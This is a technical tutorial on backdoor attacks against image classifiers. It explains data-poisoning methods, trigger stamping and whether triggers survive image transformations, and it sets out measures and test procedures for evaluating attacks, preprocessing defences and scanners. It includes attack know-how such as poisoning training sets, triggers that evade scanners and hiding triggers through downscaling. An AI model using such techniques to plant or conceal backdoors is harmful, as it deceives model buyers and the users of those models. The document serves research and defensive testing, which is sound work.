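# Testing whether backdoor triggers survive rotation, scaling, cropping and lighting changes, and what fragile triggers mean for attacks and scanners

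## Backdoor triggers and the image changes they meet

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a trigger, which can be a particular pattern, object or image change. An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list. The usual backdoor makes the classifier assign one label, chosen by the attacker and called the target label, to any picture with the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other picture, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong. Some researchers call backdoors trojans.

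Research on backdoors took off in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an outside party paid to train a model could return an accurate traffic-sign detector that labelled over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs once they carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without running the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 doctored pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, creating a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes other routes, such as editing a model's weights after training.

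The trigger in the attacker's files is an exact set of pixels, but the model may later receive an altered version because people hold cameras at an angle, apps resize uploads and the light changes. Whether the backdoor still responds has to be tested by experiment, and it depends a good deal on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

### How training plants a backdoor

Take a small case. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, used it with a trigger of 3 by 3 black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. The attacker picks some of the training images, stamps the square on each, changes their labels to the target label (say, "deer") and mixes them with the untouched images. Stamping follows a short formula:

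$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,t$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $t$ is the trigger on a canvas of the same size, and $x'$ is the stamped image. The mask $a$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each colour channel of each pixel, and the multiplication is element by element. The original image stays where $a$ is 0, and the trigger replaces it where $a$ is 1. For the corner square, $a$ is 1 at nine pixels and 0 at the other 1,015.

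An attacker can make the mark fainter by lowering $a$. Li and colleagues used a value of 0.2 for a "blended" version of the attack. At that value, a black trigger pixel darkens an image pixel of brightness 200 to 160, so the square looks like a slight smudge.

Training then runs as it would on clean data, adjusting the model's weights to reduce errors over the whole mixed set. The stamped pictures show many different things and share only a small square and the label "deer", so the easiest way to fit them is to predict "deer" whenever the square appears, whatever else the picture shows. Stamped pictures made up a quarter of the training set in the corner-square experiments of Li and colleagues, but less than 0.01 per cent in the face-recognition case.

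Two measures describe the result of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. It excludes inputs already in the target class, since the model could label those correctly without the backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored networks, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, so a customer who checked only clean accuracy would have accepted all 90. On digits with the trigger, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

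The same work contains an early hint about image changes. In the digit networks, where the trigger always sat in one corner, the first layer had filters that appeared to do nothing except recognise it. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues suggest this is partly because signs in road photographs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its sticker detector over several layers. They present this as a guess based on visualisations, but it fits the idea that variety in the training triggers shapes what a backdoor will respond to.

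Most attacks up to 2020 used a static trigger, one with the same appearance and position in every training and test image. If the trigger is a small square, for example, the training data doesn't determine whether the model will respond to the same square two pixels further left. The attacker's success rate doesn't measure this either, because every test image has the square in its original place.

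A narrow trigger can also be deliberate. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on detecting backdoors, produced 19,264 trained models for its tests, about half of them backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the programme's image triggers worked only at one place in the picture, some only in one colour, and some only on pictures of one class. To make the last kind, the team also put the trigger on pictures of other classes but left their labels correct, so that training penalised any response to the trigger alone. A tester who moves a trigger and gets no response therefore can't tell from that test whether the trigger is narrow by accident or by design.

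### Triggers and adversarial patches

Backdoor triggers resemble adversarial perturbations, a better-known attack in which someone computes a change to an input to make a finished model misclassify it. The model need not have been tampered with. The standard method searches for a small change to a picture, within a fixed limit, that raises the probability of a chosen wrong label as far as possible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) allowed large changes but confined them to one region of the picture. They optimised a patch to raise the average probability of "toaster" across random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, and then printed it. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch was placed beside the banana. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked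 much less well, so resemblance to a toaster does not explain the effect.

That sticker looks just like a backdoor trigger in use, but it works for a different reason. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to tamper with the training or the weights, and can then choose nearly any pattern, even a plain yellow Post-it. An adversarial patch requires no tampering with the training, but the attacker has to accept whatever pattern the search produces. Gu and colleagues aptly call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models".

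Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations are hard to tell apart from outside the model, and attackers can use an adversarial perturbation as a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either one. The TrojAI test team trained its models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, partly to make the two more distinct.

For the purposes of testing, though, triggers and adversarial patterns have the same problem. Each works only through the pixels that finally arrive at the model's input, so anything that alters those pixels on the way can break it. Researchers measured this for adversarial images early on. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) treated printing a picture and photographing the print as one more image transformation, and counted the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier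 afterwards. (How to turn such counts into a measure for triggers is the matter of the next section.)

Adversarial images made by standard methods often stop working when the viewpoint or lighting changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by optimising each image over a range of rescalings, rotations, shifts, brightness changes and added noise. They tested 1,000 such images, each under 1,000 new random transformations from the same range. On average, 96.4% of the transformed versions were still classified as the chosen wrong label. The earlier fragility therefore came from the method used to make the images, and optimising over the transformations removed most of it, at least within the range used.

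The lesson also applies to backdoors, except that a backdoor attacker can change the model. An adversarial attacker faces a fixed model and has to make the pattern itself robust, whereas a backdoor attacker can leave the pattern as it is and make the model tolerant by varying the trigger during training. Two models can therefore have the same corner square as their trigger and respond quite differently when it moves, so a result about "the 3 by 3 patch" is always about that patch in a particular trained model.

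### Geometric and photometric changes

Geometric transformations change where pixels lie, while photometric transformations change pixel values without moving them. Flipping the stamped CIFAR-10 image left to right moves the square to the bottom left corner and mirrors it, but keeps all nine pixel values. Dimming the same image by a fifth lowers the grey pixels from 128 to about 102 and leaves the square in its corner.

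Many everyday operations both move the trigger and change its pixel values. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves the square, and it also forces the software to compute new pixel values by averaging neighbours, because the rotated grid no longer lines up with the old one. *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes a defence, tried ten image operations against five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, using 100 randomly chosen images and their stamped counterparts. Shrinking the image to half size and enlarging it again lowered attack success the most on average. This returns the corner square to its original position and size, but its values are smeared because it covered only one and a half pixels each way in the smaller image. The result doesn't show that the triggers can't survive a change of size, because the model never received a trigger of a different size. The second most effective operation, blurring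 and then sharpening, also leaves the trigger where it was.

Image changes can also serve as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues list geometric warps among the known trigger types, and the triggers in the TrojAI models included colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture. A colour filter has no patch to move, and a test that shifts the colours may alter the trigger directly.

### Three places where images change

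Triggers first meet image changes during training, when developers routinely augment their data by training the model on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images so that it copes better with new ones. The effect on a backdoor depends on whether the trigger is stamped before or after augmentation. Li and colleagues padded and randomly cropped the images before stamping the square, so it sat in the same corner every time. If they had stamped it first, its position would have varied from copy to copy. An attacker who only contributes doctored images, as in the face-recognition case, can't choose the order. The victim augments the images after they are stamped, which may well make the backdoor tolerate the movements applied. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the stamped images before training, the corner-square backdoor kept a success rate of 100% under flips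 and shrinks of the same size. Anyone testing a backdoored model should find out, if possible, which augmentations the developers used and whether they came before or after the stamp.

Preprocessing comes next, before the model makes its prediction. An app may crop an uploaded image or resize it to the dimensions the model expects, for reasons unrelated to security. A defender may also add a step to disrupt triggers. Li and colleagues proposed flipping each incoming image, or shrinking it by a few pixels and padding it back to size with a randomly placed black border. If the altered trigger no longer works, the model is likely to label the image correctly, although the backdoor remains in the model.

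The last place a trigger meets image changes is the camera, when the trigger is a physical object such as a sticker or a pair of glasses. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors, notes that a trigger in a camera image can differ from the one used in training in size, location and angle all at once. Light and sensor noise also change the pixel values. Athalye and colleagues, who made 3D-printed adversarial objects, had to allow for colour errors in the printing as well. Because a trigger in front of a camera undergoes both geometric and photometric changes, its failure alone does not show which kind caused it.

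A successful test is no easier to interpret. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. But they tested only one picture of one sign, and their training images had already varied the sticker's size in proportion to the sign, though they had no data to match the sticker's angle to the sign's.

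### Fragile to movement, or fragile to pixel values

A trigger can fail because it has moved or, separately, because its pixel values have changed slightly in place. Li and colleagues tested for both weaknesses with the corner square. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels without moving it also cut the rate sharply, but brightening them had no effect. So even within one model, a trigger may survive pixel changes in only one direction, and a trigger that fails when shifted may still work after considerable recolouring.

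The distinction also matters for defence, because many organisations obtain finished models from third parties and never see the training data. A scanner checks a trained model for a backdoor, often by searching for a pattern that sends a large number of clean images to one label. If the trigger is fragile, fewer patterns activate the backdoor, so there are fewer for the scanner to find.

The two weaknesses may not affect a scanner equally. A search that can change any pixel can, in principle, build its pattern in the right corner, even if the trigger works only there. If the search works by making small adjustments to pixel values, it needs rough copies of the trigger to have at least some effect, so it may have no signal to guide it when the backdoor tolerates very little change in the trigger's pixels.

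## Choosing a measure of trigger survival

Suppose a tester stamps a trigger on 400 images, rotates them by 15 degrees and finds that the model still gives 132 of them the target label. (These numbers are invented, as are later ones about the same 400 images.) Whether the trigger has survived depends on how many images got the target label before the rotation, how many would get it without the trigger, and which labels the other 268 got. Researchers have built several measures from counts like these, some for backdoors and some for adversarial images, and the same experiment can look quite different depending on the measure.

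### Success before and after a change

Let $f$ be the model, $S(x)$ the stamped version of an image $x$, $y$ the image's true label and $y_t$ the target label. Li and colleagues write the attack success rate as a probability over the test images:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(S) = \Pr\left[f(S(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

The condition after the bar excludes images from the target class, as is usual. None of the 400 images belong to that class, and 392 get the target label before any rotation, so the rate is 392/400, or 98%. This is good evidence that the backdoor works, but all of it comes from upright images.

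For altered images, Li and colleagues define transformation robustness, which is the attack success rate after a transformation $T$ of the stamped image:

$$R_T(S) = \mathrm{ASR}(T(S)) = \Pr\left[f(T(S(x))) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

For the 15-degree rotation this is 132/400, or 33%. The tester adds the trigger before rotating the picture, so the trigger turns with it, as it would if someone tilted a camera. Rotating first and stamping afterwards would put an upright trigger in its usual corner of a tilted picture, which is a much easier test for the backdoor. $T$ can also be a chain of operations, such as a flip followed by a shrink. The result applies only to one transformation at one strength, so "robust to rotation" means little without an angle.

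Published success rates are not all calculated the same way. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only images that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the figure. Chen and colleagues, whose face-recognition attack assumed a system that rejects doubtful matches, counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. Under their rule, a rotation could lower the success rate without changing any image's top label, by making the model less confident. A tester comparing two papers on the same trigger should first check how each calculates its success rate.

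### Subtracting what happens without a trigger

Rotation causes classification errors even without a backdoor. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 images by random angles of up to 30 degrees, which lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 75.4%. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2.7% of the images.

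So the tester also needs to rotate the same 400 images without the trigger. Say 12 of them get the target label. The base rate $b$ is then 3%, and the simplest correction subtracts it:

$$R_T(S) - b = 33\% - 3\% = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

The trigger can only make a difference to the 97% of images that the rotation alone would not have sent to the target. A slightly different correction therefore divides by that share, which gives $(0.33 - 0.03)/(1 - 0.03)$, or about 31%. This assumes that the trigger works equally often on the other 3%. The two corrections give nearly the same result here, but they would not with a base rate of 30%.

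The base rate also helps detect a problem that Li and colleagues noticed. If only the stamped training images were shrunk and padded, the model could learn the black border as a second trigger, and the tester would credit the corner square with successes that the border caused. Li and colleagues therefore transformed the clean training images too when they tested their strengthened attacks. A tester who didn't train the model can't do that, but a high target rate on padded images without the square would suggest that the border is acting as a trigger.

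Other controls change the trigger or the model. Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong trigger, which they call a wrong key, produced the target label. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this count, so even hesitant matches counted against the attack. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a study of text classifiers, instead feeds the triggered inputs to a model with clean training data, and takes the difference in success between the two models:

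$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \left|\mathrm{ASR}(f_{\text{poisoned}}) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_{\text{clean}})\right|$$

In that study, the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications in the stealthy text attacks. An image trigger could mislead a tester in the same way if it covered the object or resembled something from the target class. Running the triggered images through a clean model would reveal this, but testing rotated images without the trigger wouldn't. An auditor who has only the suspect model can only use the untriggered images and perhaps some wrong triggers.

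### How much the percentage could vary

Another set of 400 images would give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate, given an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ images:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.33$ and $n = 400$, the centre is 33.2% and the margin is 4.6 points, which gives an interval of about 28.6% to 37.8%. The interval for the base rate, 12 out of 400, is about 1.7% to 5.2%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the two rates.

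The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives nearly the same interval for mid-range rates but is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where trigger tests often land. If none of 100 rotated images reaches the target, the familiar interval has zero width. The Wilson interval extends to 3.7%, so the test can't rule out a trigger that still works on one image in thirty.

Both formulas treat the images as independent draws tested on one trained model, so they don't cover every source of variation. Rotating each of the 400 images to ten angles produces 4,000 results from only 400 independent images. A second model trained with the same trigger and recipe might respond differently, and testing more images on the first model won't show whether it does.

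### Leaving the target label and returning to the true one

The attack success rate only records whether an image gets the target label. Work on adversarial images began with a count of something else. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after a transformation:

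$$d = \frac{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\left[1 - c(x'_k)\right]\,c(T(x'_k))}{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\left[1 - c(x'_k)\right]}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the model gives an image its true label and 0 otherwise, $x_k$ is a clean image, and $x'_k$ is its attacked version, which for a backdoor is the stamped image. The denominator counts only images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked.

If the 132 images that still reach the target after rotation are all among the 392 that reached it before, then 260 images have left the target label. If the model also classified all 400 images correctly without the trigger, and 180 of the 260 return to their true label, the destruction rate is 180/392, or 46%. But the trigger has lost 260/392, or 66%, of its successes. The destruction rate leaves out the other 80 images, whose new label is neither the true one nor the attacker's target.

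The right measure depends on what the attacker wanted. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives separate formulas for attacks that aim for any wrong label and attacks that aim for a particular one. The 80 images count as successes for the first kind of attack and failures for the second. The paper also uses the destruction rate for rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression, so the measure isn't limited to photographs.

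The measure was first used on photographs, however. For each setting, Kurakin and colleagues printed 102 clean images and their adversarial versions on an office printer, then photographed them with a phone. They didn't closely control the lighting or camera angle, but software used codes in the corners of each page to warp every picture back to its original shape and size. The test therefore measures mainly the effects of blur, noise and colour, and only slightly those of position or angle.

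Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of making the images. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, photographing destroyed 12.5% of the images from a one-step method, 40.4% from a method that takes many small steps, and 72.2% from a many-step method that aims for the label the model considers least likely. They suggest that the many-step methods find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that a camera does not preserve.

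A second version of the experiment used only images that the model misclassified confidently in digital form, because an attacker would pick promising images. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the one-step method, as one might expect, but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two many-step methods. Strong digital success therefore didn't reliably predict which images would still fool the model after being photographed, and there is no obvious reason to think a 98% success rate on upright images better predicts whether a trigger survives rotation.

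The 12.5% figure has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 24%, because the clean and adversarial accuracies at that setting imply that only between 50 and 65 of the 102 images qualified for the denominator. The destruction rate also can't always reach 100%. In the second version of the one-step test, the model classified every clean image correctly before printing but only 81.8% correctly in the photographs. Even if the camera had completely removed the adversarial pattern, about a fifth of the images would still have had a wrong label, limiting the destruction rate to about 80%.

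In a further experiment, they applied one change at a time in software to 1,000 adversarial images. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the images from the first two methods and under 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of those from the many-step methods. A backdoor learned from a bold black square may well respond differently to these changes than adversarial images do.

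### Averaging over a range of conditions

A trigger in the world doesn't meet one rotation of exactly 15 degrees. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a distribution of transformations and measuring the probability that a random draw from it still gives the attacker's label. They call this adversariality. Applied to a trigger, it is the average of transformation robustness over the distribution $p$:

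$$\bar R = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[R_{T_\theta}(S)\right]$$

where $\theta$ holds the settings of the transformation, such as the angle. In practice the tester draws many settings at random and averages the results.

Their 96.4% for flat images was measured under rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling between 0.9 and 1.4, small changes in brightness, some noise, and any shift that kept the image in the frame. Under the same changes, the original images got the attacker's label 0.01% of the time. This base rate is so low partly because ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 labels. With a ten-class model, an error is more likely to land on the attacker's label by chance.

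Athalye and colleagues then computed colour patterns for simulated three-dimensional objects. They gave each of ten objects 20 random target labels and tested every combination in 100 random poses. Success averaged 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points between combinations and a long tail of patterns that seldom worked. A report on several triggers should therefore give the spread as well as the average.

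They also printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier called the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. For the baseball, with "espresso" as the target, the split was 59, 31 and 10. So the turtle missed its target in 18% of photographs but got its true label in only 2%, which is the third-class effect on a real object. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. An application that reacts to anything resembling a weapon would also have reacted wrongly in most of those cases. The photographers walked around the objects, so these percentages describe the views they happened to take and aren't an average over a defined distribution.

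The choice of distribution can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the invented trigger succeeds at these rates:

| Rotation | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 61% | 33% | 12% |

If the five angles are equally likely, the mean is 58.8%. If half of all pictures are upright and the other four angles make up 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the mean is about 80%. Both figures are correct for the same trigger, but they apply to cameras that capture different mixes of angles.

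### Looking for the worst case

The mean of 58.8% also does not show that the trigger works on only 12% of images at 20 degrees. That is the attacker's worst case, $\min_\theta R_{T_\theta}(S)$. The defender's worst case is the maximum, which here is 98% at no rotation, so a report that gives a "worst case" should state whether it is the attacker's or the defender's.

A stricter measure counts an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every transformation tested. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 in all. The accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 60.9% under random rotations and shifts, and to 2.8% under the stricter measure. Most of the images that failed were misclassified at only a few of the 775 settings, which barely affects an average.

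The equivalent for a trigger is the share of images that get the target label at every setting in the range:

$$W = \Pr\left[f(T_\theta(S(x))) = y_t \text{ for every } \theta \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

$W$ can't exceed the lowest point of the curve, so it is at most 12% in the example. It could be lower if some images that survive 20 degrees fail at 10. This is plausible because the angles that fooled classifiers in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments did not form one continuous range.

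Testing a grid of settings is tedious but hard to avoid. Engstrom and colleagues also tried following the model's gradients towards bad settings, but this left accuracy at 62.7%, far above the true worst case. Trying ten random settings per image brought it down to 20.1%. The grid needn't be very fine, at least for ordinary classification. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found only slightly lower accuracy with 7,500 settings than with 775. Small triggers may need a finer grid, because five shifts across a range of three pixels either way are a pixel and a half apart, which is half the width of a three-pixel square.

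### Which measure for which test

To estimate the risk of an attack, the natural choice is expected success over the conditions that the system will actually meet, with the base rate subtracted. The distribution should come from the deployment, for example from the angles at which the cameras really see signs. If the attacker can choose the moment or hold the trigger straight, the maximum over the range is the safer figure. (A camera that films continuously gives the attacker many attempts, so success per frame can understate success per encounter.)

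A defence that transforms inputs should be tested for transformation robustness at exactly the settings the defender will use, but a low value doesn't show that triggered images get their true labels. *BDFirewall* (2025), which proposes such a defence, reports three rates after its processing step $P$: how often clean images get their true label, $f(P(x)) = y$; how often triggered images get theirs, $f(P(S(x))) = y$; and how often triggered images still get the target label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, also reports the last two separately. If the 15-degree rotation were a defence, attack success would be 33%. Assuming the eight images that never reached the target keep their true labels, accuracy on triggered images would be 47%, and the remaining 20% would get a wrong label other than the target. That 20% counts as a success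 against the attacker, but it's still a failure for a user who needs the right answer.

Scanners need a different measure because they don't have access to the attacker's stamped images. For a scanner that searches over pixel values, the more relevant curve is the trigger's pixel tolerance, which the tester measures by keeping the trigger in place and changing its pixel values by growing amounts. The tester then compares that curve with the scanner's own score. The scanner ABS, for instance, uses REASR, the attack success rate of the trigger it reconstructs. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes backdoored models whose real trigger worked more than 99% of the time, yet their REASR was almost the same as a clean model's, and ABS passed them. A near-perfect attack success rate is therefore no evidence that a scanner will detect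 the backdoor, and the scanner's score also needs a base rate from clean models of the same kind.

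## Running a digital transformation test

In a digital transformation test, the tester stamps a known trigger on ordinary test images, alters the images in software and counts the labels the model gives them. The test needs no camera or printer. Only someone with both the trigger and the model can run it, such as a researcher who planted the backdoor or a defender trying out a preprocessing step. Most misleading results come from small settings, such as how the software fills the empty corners of a rotated image.

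### The procedure in order

1. Fix the model and the trigger. Save the weights, and write down the trigger's exact pixel values, position, size and opacity. These can change even within one paper: Li and colleagues gave the corner square grey pixels of value 128 when they studied its position, and white pixels of 255 when they tested defences. Note the training augmentation as well. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), augmentation made a one-corner trigger essentially ineffective but raised the success of a four-corner version. A tester who never runs the untransformed images could blame rotation for the failure of a backdoor that never worked.

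2. Choose the transformations and their ranges, from the deployment if possible. Otherwise a broad grid is safer than one or two favourites. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to backdoored models. Clean accuracy fell in much the same way under most of them, but attack success held up under some and collapsed under others. The grid needs several strengths too. On one dataset, the trigger in *PASTA* (2026), an attack on a type of image model called a vision transformer, had a success rate of 99.6% after a 3 by 3 Gaussian blur and 3.9% after a 5 by 5 one.

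3. Stamp each image, transform the result, and then apply whatever resizing and normalisation the model normally uses. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) follows this practice, applying JPEG compression, colour reduction and affine changes (rotation, scaling, shifting and shearing) to each image just before the model receives it.

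4. At every setting, record the attack success rate on the stamped images. Put unstamped copies through the same transformation, and record their accuracy and how often they get the target label. Reuse the random draws, so that each stamped image and its copy turn by the same angle.

5. Repeat with new random draws and, if possible, with models trained from other random seeds. Results also vary with the network design: after the same two-pixel shrink, a faint corner square still worked on 40.8% of images in one of Li and colleagues' networks and 18.2% in another.

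6. Test combinations last, because their number grows quickly. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPSWEEP*, started with 71 image functions and tried each one alone on three backdoored models, using 200 stamped and 200 clean images per model. They discarded every function that failed to keep clean accuracy above 70% on all three, and shortlisted the six with the lowest average attack success. Six functions allow 63 combinations, whereas 71 functions allow 2,485 pairs alone. The shortcut can miss two functions that only work together.

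Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on transformed clean images before trying the combinations, because they wanted a defence. A test that measures the original backdoor should leave the weights unchanged.

Step 4 measures clean accuracy so that a broken classifier isn't mistaken for a fragile trigger. When *Lite-BD* tested shrinking and padding on a traffic-sign model with a blended trigger, attack success fell from 99.7% to 0.7%, but the model then recognised only 5.5% of clean signs. In contrast, when Li and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, accuracy on clean images fell to 36.4% but the corner-square trigger still worked every time.

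Fixed strengths are easier to interpret than random ones. Li and colleagues used a standard colour-jitter function with maximum strengths of up to 0.4. At 0.4, the function multiplies each image's brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, so the resulting success rate averages barely visible changes with strong ones. A tester can find where the trigger fails by running brightness factors of 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 separately.

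### Stamping before or after the transformation

The order in step 3 matters because a transformation can act on the picture, on the trigger or on both. Take the stamping formula $S(x) = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$, with clean image $x$, mask $a$ and trigger $t$. For transformations that only copy pixels to new places, such as flips, there are three possible results:

$$T(S(x)) = (1 - T(a))\,T(x) + T(a)\,T(t)$$

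$$S(T(x)) = (1 - a)\,T(x) + a\,t$$

$$S_T(x) = (1 - T(a))\,x + T(a)\,T(t)$$

Interpolation makes these equations approximate, but the distinction still holds. The first line is the ordinary test, in which picture and trigger change together.

In the second line, the picture changes but the trigger stays exactly as it was in training. A high success rate here means that the backdoor works on tilted or cropped pictures, but doesn't show whether a tilted or cropped trigger would work. This test can still be appropriate when the attack keeps the trigger fixed. A mark on a camera lens stays in the same corner of the frame however the camera turns, and an attacker who edits the file after all the resizing can put the trigger exactly where it was in training.

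The third line changes only the trigger. *Trembling triggers*, a study of backdoored face recognition, used this order. It rotated, resized, shifted or recoloured a square trigger and then blended it into an otherwise unaltered photograph. The face stays as easy to recognise as before, so a drop in attack success must come from the trigger or from which part of the face it now covers. The test is unrealistic, though, because neither a camera nor a preprocessing step would rotate the trigger and leave the rest of the picture upright.

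Running all three tests can show why an attack fails. If attack success collapses in the first and third tests but not in the second, the change to the trigger is responsible. If it collapses in the second as well, the altered picture is interfering with the backdoor even when the trigger is unchanged.

### How far the trigger moves

"Rotation by 10 degrees" means little for a trigger until the tester works out where the trigger goes. Number the rows and columns of a 32 by 32 image from 0 to 31. The 3 by 3 corner square then occupies rows and columns 29 to 31, with its centre at (30, 30), and the centre of the image is at (15.5, 15.5). Any mix of rotation, scaling and shifting moves a point $p$ by

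$$d(p) = (A - I)(p - c) + u$$

where $c$ is the centre of the image, $A$ is the matrix for the rotation and scaling, $I$ is the identity matrix and $u$ is the shift. For a pure rotation by an angle $\theta$, the length of the move is

$$|d| = 2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

where $r$ is the trigger's distance from the centre. The corner square is 14.5 pixels from the centre in each direction, so $r$ is about 20.5. A 10-degree rotation therefore moves it $2 \times 20.5 \times \sin 5°$, or about 3.6 pixels, which is a little more than its own width. A trigger in the middle of the picture would turn but stay put.

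The 3.6-pixel shift also moves the square over the edge of the image. Its new centre is 16.8 pixels from the middle of the image in one direction, and the frame ends at 16. If the software keeps the frame at 32 by 32, only about 23% of the square's area remains in the picture. At 15 degrees, practically nothing remains. A low success rate at these angles is therefore not evidence that the model does not respond to a rotated trigger, because the input contains little or none of the trigger.

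Some tools avoid this by enlarging the canvas to fit the whole rotated picture, which makes the canvas about 37 pixels wide at 10 degrees. Shrinking it back to 32 pixels keeps the square in the frame but reduces the square's width from 3 pixels to 2.6 and moves it about 4.3 pixels along the edge. A "10-degree rotation" can therefore remove most of the trigger or shrink and move it, depending on the tool.

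The effect of shrinking is easier to measure from the left or top edge of the image, which is 30.5 pixels from the square's centre. Shrinking the image to 28 pixels reduces this distance to $30.5 \times 28/32$, or about 26.7. Random padding then adds 0 to 4 pixels on that side, so the centre ends up between 26.7 and 30.7 pixels from the edge. The square therefore moves between about -3.8 and +0.2 pixels on each axis, where a minus sign means left or up.

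Whole-pixel padding allows five positions per axis, or 25 in total. One of them puts the square within a fifth of a pixel of its original place on both axes. If all 25 are equally likely, the trigger hardly moves in about 4% of the images, though it is slightly smaller and blurred. The tester should save the padding offsets, because a success rate of a few per cent may come almost entirely from those images.

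Cropping can remove the trigger altogether. A central 28-pixel crop keeps rows and columns 2 to 29, which leaves just one of the square's nine pixels. A randomly placed 28-pixel crop has 25 possible positions, of which one keeps the whole square, eight keep part of it and 16 keep none. It's more useful to report attack success separately for images that keep the whole trigger, part of it or none, because a single average would mostly measure how often the crop missed the corner.

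Text models have a similar problem when software truncates long inputs. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, a LessWrong post, recommends checking whether the trigger was deleted before counting an apparent failure. For images, the simplest check is to draw the trigger's mask as a white square on a black background and run it through the same code, with empty areas filled in black. The sum of the mask's pixel values afterward, divided by the sum before and corrected for any change of scale, gives the share of the trigger still in the frame. This check also catches bugs such as rotation about the wrong point.

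### Settings that change the result

Interpolation determines the new pixel values whenever the grid changes. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies pixels without blending them, so shrinking from 32 columns to 28 drops four. Software that samples at the left edge of each new pixel drops columns 7, 15, 23 and 31. It drops the same rows, which shrinks the corner square to 2 by 2. Software that samples at the centre of each new pixel drops columns 3, 11, 19 and 27 and leaves the square whole. Bilinear interpolation, which Li and colleagues used for shrinking, blends neighbouring pixels, so the edges of the square take on some of the picture beside it.

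Abbasi and colleagues note that attackers can use the downscaling step to conceal triggers. A test of a deployed system should therefore use that system's own resizing code.

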